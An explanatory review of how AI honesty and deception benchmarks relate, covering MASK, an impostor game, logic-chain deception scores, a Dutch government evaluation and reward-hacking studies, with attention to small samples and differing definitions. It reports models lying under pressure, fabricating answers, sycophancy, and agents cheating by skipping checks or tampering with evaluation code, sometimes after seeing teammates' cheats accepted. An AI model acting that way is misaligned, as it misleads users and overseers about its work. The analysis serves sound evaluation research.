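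Each of 12 models played 96 games as the impostors. Ahn and colleagues expected the models with higher MASK scores to win fewer of them. The correlation was −0.16, in the expected direction but far from significant (p = 0.61). The 95 percent interval runs from about −0.67 to 0.45, so the true relation could be strongly negative, absent or moderately positive. Kimi-K2.5 and Gemma4-26B-A4B had similar MASK scores (58 and 55) but won 67 and 37 percent of their games.

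The main problem is that there are only 12 models. With so few, a correlation must exceed about 0.58 in either direction to be significant at the 5 percent level, whereas about 0.045 would be enough with the 1,916 people in Thielmann and colleagues' study. If the true correlation were −0.3, a study of 12 models would fail to detect it about 85 percent of the time. Luck in the games is a smaller problem. Judging by the published win rates, it accounts for only about a fifth of the variance between models, and correcting for it would move the correlation only to about −0.18.

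Ahn and colleagues also ran a regression on all 1,152 games. A MASK score 10 points higher was associated with 8 percent lower odds of winning, again not a significant result (p = 0.24). Analyzing games instead of models makes the estimate look more precise than it is, because the games involve only 12 different MASK scores.

Even with more models, the two scores would be hard to compare, because the win rate measures skill at deception in a game that calls for it, while MASK measures how often a model makes false statements under pressure. A person can be good at bluffing in poker and never cheat on a die roll. Impostors can also win without deceiving anyone if the game reaches its time limit before the crewmates finish their tasks.

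### Two scores from one set of questions

Wu, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies*, found much closer agreement between two measures of deception in 16 models. The Spearman correlation, which compares the models' ranks, was above 0.69. With so few models, the confidence interval around 0.69 is wide, from roughly 0.3 to 0.9, but it excludes zero.

Both measures come from the same logic questions. Each question lists who can contact whom among up to 80 invented people and asks whether one person can reach another through a chain of contacts. The chain is complete in some questions and missing one link in others.

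The "deceptive intention" score compares a model's accuracy on complete chains with its accuracy on broken ones. A model that is usually right about complete chains but often answers yes for broken ones gets a high score, which Wu and colleagues interpret as a tendency to fabricate the missing link. For the "deceptive behavior" score, the tester asks about a long broken chain, then asks a shorter question that depends on the same missing link. The score is the share of cases in which the model gets the long question wrong and the short one right. Wu and colleagues treat the answer to the short question as the model's belief and the answer to the long one as a statement that contradicts it.

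They acknowledge that neither score alone shows deception. A systematic error could give a model a high intention score, and guessing when a question is too hard could give it a high behavior score. They argue that high scores on both are strong evidence of deception.

But the two scores are calculated partly from the same answers. Suppose two models are always right about complete chains, but one is right about 80 percent of broken chains and the other about 50 percent. Their intention scores are 0.22 and 0.69. Their behavior scores can't exceed 20 and 50 percent, because only wrong answers about broken chains can count toward them. Some of the correlation therefore follows from the arithmetic. Similarly, people's average claim and their number of claimed sixes would correlate if both came from the same ten die rolls.

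The intention and behavior scores can also diverge within a single model. When Wu and colleagues gave two models an extra prompt in which the user had a strong hunch that a path existed, the intention scores shifted toward fabrication, but the behavior scores barely changed.

Wu and colleagues' clearest evidence of a lasting difference between models is that, within the task, each model kept its own bias as the chains got longer. OpenAI's o3-mini tended to deny links that existed, while the other three models they examined most closely tended to invent links.

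### GPT-5 at both ends of the ranking

In *From Values to Benchmarks*, Samson, Gornishka and colleagues (2026) evaluated more than 30 models for use by Dutch government bodies. They measured factuality with three sets of general questions in Dutch, and honesty with 530 prompts that a model can't or shouldn't simply answer, for example because the question contains a false premise or leaves out necessary information. The honesty score is the share of these prompts for which the model acknowledged the problem.

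| Model | Factuality | Honesty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | 0.76 | 0.14 |
| Mistral Medium 2505 | 0.75 | 0.21 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 0.71 | 0.21 |

Across all the models, those with higher factuality scores tended to have slightly higher honesty scores. GPT-5 was an exception, with the highest factuality score and the lowest honesty score. GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, scored 0.43 on honesty.

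Samson and colleagues suggest that developers may have trained recent models to seem helpful, which rewards confident answers. The study's settings may also have contributed, because Samson and colleagues turned off the models' step-by-step reasoning or reduced it as far as possible. This could particularly disadvantage models that normally depend on it.

GPT-5 scored high on MASK in Ahn and colleagues' experiment but came last on the Dutch test, much as a person can declare all their income and then lie about a die roll. The tests' different definitions of honesty may be enough to explain GPT-5's results. If a model confidently gives the same wrong answer with and without pressure, MASK counts the answer as a mistake rather than a lie. The Dutch test counts a confident answer to an unanswerable question as a failure of honesty.

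### What each test calls honesty

Other researchers define honesty in other ways. In *The Personality Illusion*, Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025) measured it by calibration, which is how well a model's stated confidence matches its accuracy. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026, measures how often models cheat when they carry out tasks as agents. Researchers call this reward hacking, which means passing a task's checks without doing the task as intended.

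| Measure | Models | What counts as honest |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MASK, as used by Ahn and colleagues | 12 | Not contradicting its own neutral answer under pressure |
| Wu and colleagues, behavior score | 16 | Not contradicting a correct short answer on a longer question |
| Samson and colleagues | More than 30 | Acknowledging what it can't or shouldn't answer |
| Han and colleagues | 12 | Stating confidence that matches its accuracy |
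| Gray Swan, reward hacking | 20 | Completing a task without cheating |

A model could do well on any one of these measures and badly on the rest. For example, a model that refuses to lie under pressure may still be overconfident, and one that admits its limits in conversation may still tamper with a test of its code.

Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) uses a stricter definition of dishonesty. A statement is dishonest only if it contradicts the model's internal beliefs and the model has an explicit or implicit intent to make a person accept it as true, so a confident guess is not dishonest.

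Researchers can use even the same questions for different purposes. Samson and colleagues included a translation of TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite plausible but false answers, in their factuality score. *Disentangling Robustness and Sycophancy in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) uses TruthfulQA to measure sycophancy, the tendency to go along with a user's opinion. A low correlation between two "honesty" scores may therefore only show that the testers measured different things.

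### What carries over from people

Scores on similar tests should correlate more strongly than scores on different ones, as they seem to with people. The results above fit this, since Wu and colleagues' two scores correlate far more strongly than scores on MASK and the impostor game do. But this is weak evidence, because the two studies used different models and Wu and colleagues' two scores are calculated from some of the same answers.

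In Gray Swan's tests, Google's Gemini 4 Hydrogen cheated in 18.6 percent of runs and had a sycophancy rate of 17.0 percent. These similar rates don't show that models that cheat more are also more sycophantic, just as similar average cheating rates on two tasks don't show that the same people cheat on both. Testing this would require comparing both rates across many models.

An average over scenarios can also hide differences between them. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that Gray Swan's 25 cheating scenarios cover 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant. Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0 percent of runs. A model could reach that rate by cheating every time in two scenarios and never in the others, or by cheating about 8 percent of the time in every scenario. Correlating cheating rates between scenarios across the 20 models would show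 whether the same models cheat in each.

Thaman's *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) is another suitable set of tasks. It gives 13 models chances to skip checks, infer answers from nearby data or tamper with the functions that evaluate their work. A researcher could test whether a model that cheats in one of these ways also cheats in the others.

Unequal cheating rates between tests also limit how strongly models' scores can correlate. In the extreme case, every model cheats on a test. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) describes tests by the UK's AI Security Institute in which all five models cheated on cybersecurity tasks. If a tester records only whether a model ever cheated, all five get the same score, so their scores can't correlate with those on any other test. Recording how often each model cheats avoids this, unless the rates are also nearly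 the same.

### More runs but few independent models

Testers can run a model many times and keep a complete record of its work, so luck is a much smaller problem than it is with people. In a die-roll task, for instance, they could put the result in the prompt and compare it with the model's report.

Cheating is harder to recognize in complicated tasks, and testers often rely on human reviewers or another language model to identify it. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) plants shortcuts in coding tasks so that a program can automatically detect whether a model has taken one. The Bluetooth die likewise makes cheating automatically detectable in experiments with people.

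More runs make each model's score more precise, but they don't add models to the comparison. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms*, Vaid (2026) ran experiments with 20,111 agents, all copies of six models. That is plenty of agents for estimating what makes them cheat, but a correlation between two tests across the six models would have to exceed 0.81 to be significant.

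Copies of one model can also behave very differently depending on what they have just seen. Among agents in Vaid's experiments that had seen a teammate's cheat get accepted, 70 percent cheated on a new problem, compared with 32 percent of those that had seen an empty record of their teammates' work. A model's settings affect its behavior too. When Ahn and colleagues raised GPT-5-mini's reasoning effort, its win rate as an impostor fell from 58 to 21 percent. If two testers use different settings, a low correlation between their tests may be due to the settings rather than inconsistency in the models.

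Models from the same developer are not independent cases, since they may share training data and methods. Ahn and colleagues' 12 models came from only four developers. If all the models from each developer behaved identically, there would be only four independent cases, and a correlation would have to exceed 0.95 to be significant. Real models from the same developer are less alike than that. According to Faisal, the seven lowest cheating rates in Gray Swan's tests all belong to OpenAI and Anthropic models, but Google's models range from 8.0 percent for Gemini 4 Neon to 62.8 percent for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

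A correlation across models may therefore partly reflect differences between developers, just as the link that Duch and colleagues found may partly reflect differences between countries. Researchers can check whether the correlation also holds among models from the same developer, but that leaves even fewer cases.

### Separating honesty from capability

General capability can make two scores rise together even if they have nothing else in common. Among Ahn and colleagues' models, win rates as impostor and as crewmate correlated at 0.71. The two roles have opposite aims, so some models are probably just better at the game. If two honesty tests each correlate at 0.7 with capability and are otherwise unrelated, they will correlate with each other at 0.49.

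Differences in capability can also hide a link between the two scores. If more capable models resist pressure better on MASK and also win more often as impostors, that would raise the correlation between the scores and could cancel out a real tendency for honest models to deceive less well. Comparing models with similar win rates as crewmates would be a fairer test.

Greater capability can go with worse scores, even within one model. *Disentangling Robustness and Sycophancy in Multilingual LLMs* compares each model's results across six languages and finds that the models tended to be more sycophantic in the languages where they answered more accurately. For one model, Qwen, the rank correlation on a set of knowledge questions was 0.88. Comparing a model with itself rules out differences between developers, but six languages are very few cases.

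Asking models to describe themselves has so far been a poor substitute for testing them. Han and colleagues gave 12 models personality questionnaires and five behavioral tasks, including their calibration test. Only about 24 percent of the links between traits and behavior were statistically significant, and 52 percent of those were in the direction expected from research on people, when chance would give 50 percent. The questionnaires did not include Honesty-Humility, a trait linked to cheating in people.

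### Changing a model to see which scores move

Researchers can also alter a model directly and see which of its scores change, which doesn't require many models. According to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian news report on Gray Swan's tests, Anthropic found in August 2026 that models that had learned to cheat in training went on to more serious misbehavior. This is better evidence than a correlation across a dozen models that one kind of cheating leads to another, but it doesn't show that models that differ for other reasons rank in the same order on every test.

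Changes to a model can also raise its honesty scores. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports an experiment in which researchers adjusted Llama-3.3-70B's internal activity while it generated text, to make it more honest. They tested the adjustments on their own scenarios and then on MASK, where the model's honesty score rose from 53.6 percent to between 75.5 and 81.2 percent, depending on the method.

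The gains were largest for well-known facts and facts supplied in the prompt, and smaller for scenarios less like the researchers' own, such as those about statistics. This fits the idea that honesty carries over best between similar tests. But the adjustments could also have made the model less obedient, which would raise its MASK score because so many of the prompts are designed to elicit a falsehood. Giving the adjusted model harmless but tedious requests would help test this. If it refused them more often than before the adjustments, disobedience would probably explain at least part of the gain.
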